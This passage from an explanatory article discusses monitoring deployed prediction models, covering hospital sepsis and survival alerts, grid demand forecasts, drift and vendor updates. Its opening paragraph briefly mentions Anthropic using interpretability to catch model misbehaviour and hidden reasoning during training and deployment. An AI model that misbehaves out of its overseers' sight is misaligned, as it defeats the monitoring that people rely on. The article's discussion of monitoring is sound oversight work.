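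Anthropic has closer access to its own models than a bank has to a vendor's. Lindsey writes that the company needs interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and deployment, partly because its newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team has also helped investigate recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The purpose of this work is to find misconduct and its causes, whereas a fraud analyst mainly needs to know which of a model's ordinary answers are wrong.

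### Outcomes that arrive late or change

MISO learns the true demand within a day, and its forecast has little effect on how much electricity people use. Few operators get feedback that is both this fast and this little affected by the model's own predictions. A hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival must wait at least a month to find out that the model has started to fail. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also tracking how well the model predicts five-day survival. A change in its five-day performance gives an earlier warning, though it could miss a fault that affects only predictions of later deaths.

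Waiting for the outcome doesn't help if the operator's response changes it. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated clinicians who act on a model's alerts and prevent some of the events it predicts. The model never changed, but its measured performance fell as clinicians responded more often and more successfully.

Suppose an alarm sounds for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 600 of the 1,000 would deteriorate without help. Nurses prevent 200 of these deteriorations. The records then show 400 correct alarms out of 1,000, and the alarm seems to be right 40% of the time when it was really right 60% of the time. Ansari and colleagues correct for this with

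$$\text{true precision} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

Here $P(D \mid A)$ is the recorded share of alarms followed by deterioration, $P(A)$ is the share of patients with an alarm, and $CE$ is the alarm's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, $CE$ is −200/10,000, or −2%, so the true precision is 40% + 2%/10% = 60%.

$CE$ is hard to find because the hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works from patients whom clinicians chose to treat, and it can't be sure it has accounted for every reason behind their choices. It could hide the alarm for randomly chosen patients, which would give a fair comparison but might deprive those patients of help. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids the problem only until the hospital switches the alarm on.

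Clinicians' responses can also make a model look better. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that counts a patient as possibly infected only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts these orders could therefore turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

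In the worst case, a harmful model keeps looking accurate. If doctors give less treatment to patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients will die, and the records will seem to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can harm patients this way while still ranking them accurately by risk. A fall in AUROC after deployment may mean that the model is helping. The hospital can't interpret the AUROC without knowing how clinicians responded to each output.

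### Drift, updates and vendors

Models can also get worse when conditions change, such as when a laboratory buys new equipment or a hospital begins to treat different patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the sepsis model, but they followed it for less than six months.

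A readable model might make drift easier to correct. Triebe and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns, when people stopped commuting. An operator could expect weekday demand to rise at nodes in residential areas and fall in business districts, while temperature affected demand much as before. With an additive model, the operator could then adjust only the weekly component at each kind of node. This use is plausible, though the researchers describe it only as a possibility.

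An update that solves one problem can create another, because it may change when the model makes the errors that operators have learned to expect. The Michigan study had counted a score of 6 or more as an alert under the first sepsis model. The second model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan to catch 60% of cases, so a score that clinicians had come to recognise now meant something different. According to Wong and colleagues, the four health systems changed only which model triggered the alerts, and kept the rest of their clinical workflow the same. The study did not examine whether clinicians noticed the difference or changed how much they relied on the alerts. Updates can also disrupt a monitor like the one at Barclays. Tatsat and Shater warn that a feature's meaning may change when the developer releases a new version of the model, so the bank would have to retest its probes after each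 update.

An organisation that operates a model often can't look inside it. Mass General Brigham trained the second version of Epic's model on its own patients, but Epic chose the type of model, its inputs and its settings. The Barclays method needs access to the model's activations, so a bank can use it on open-weight models but not on most commercial ones. A bank or hospital without that access can still record the model's scores, find out what happened in each case, and count how often the two matched, as the Michigan researchers did with patients.
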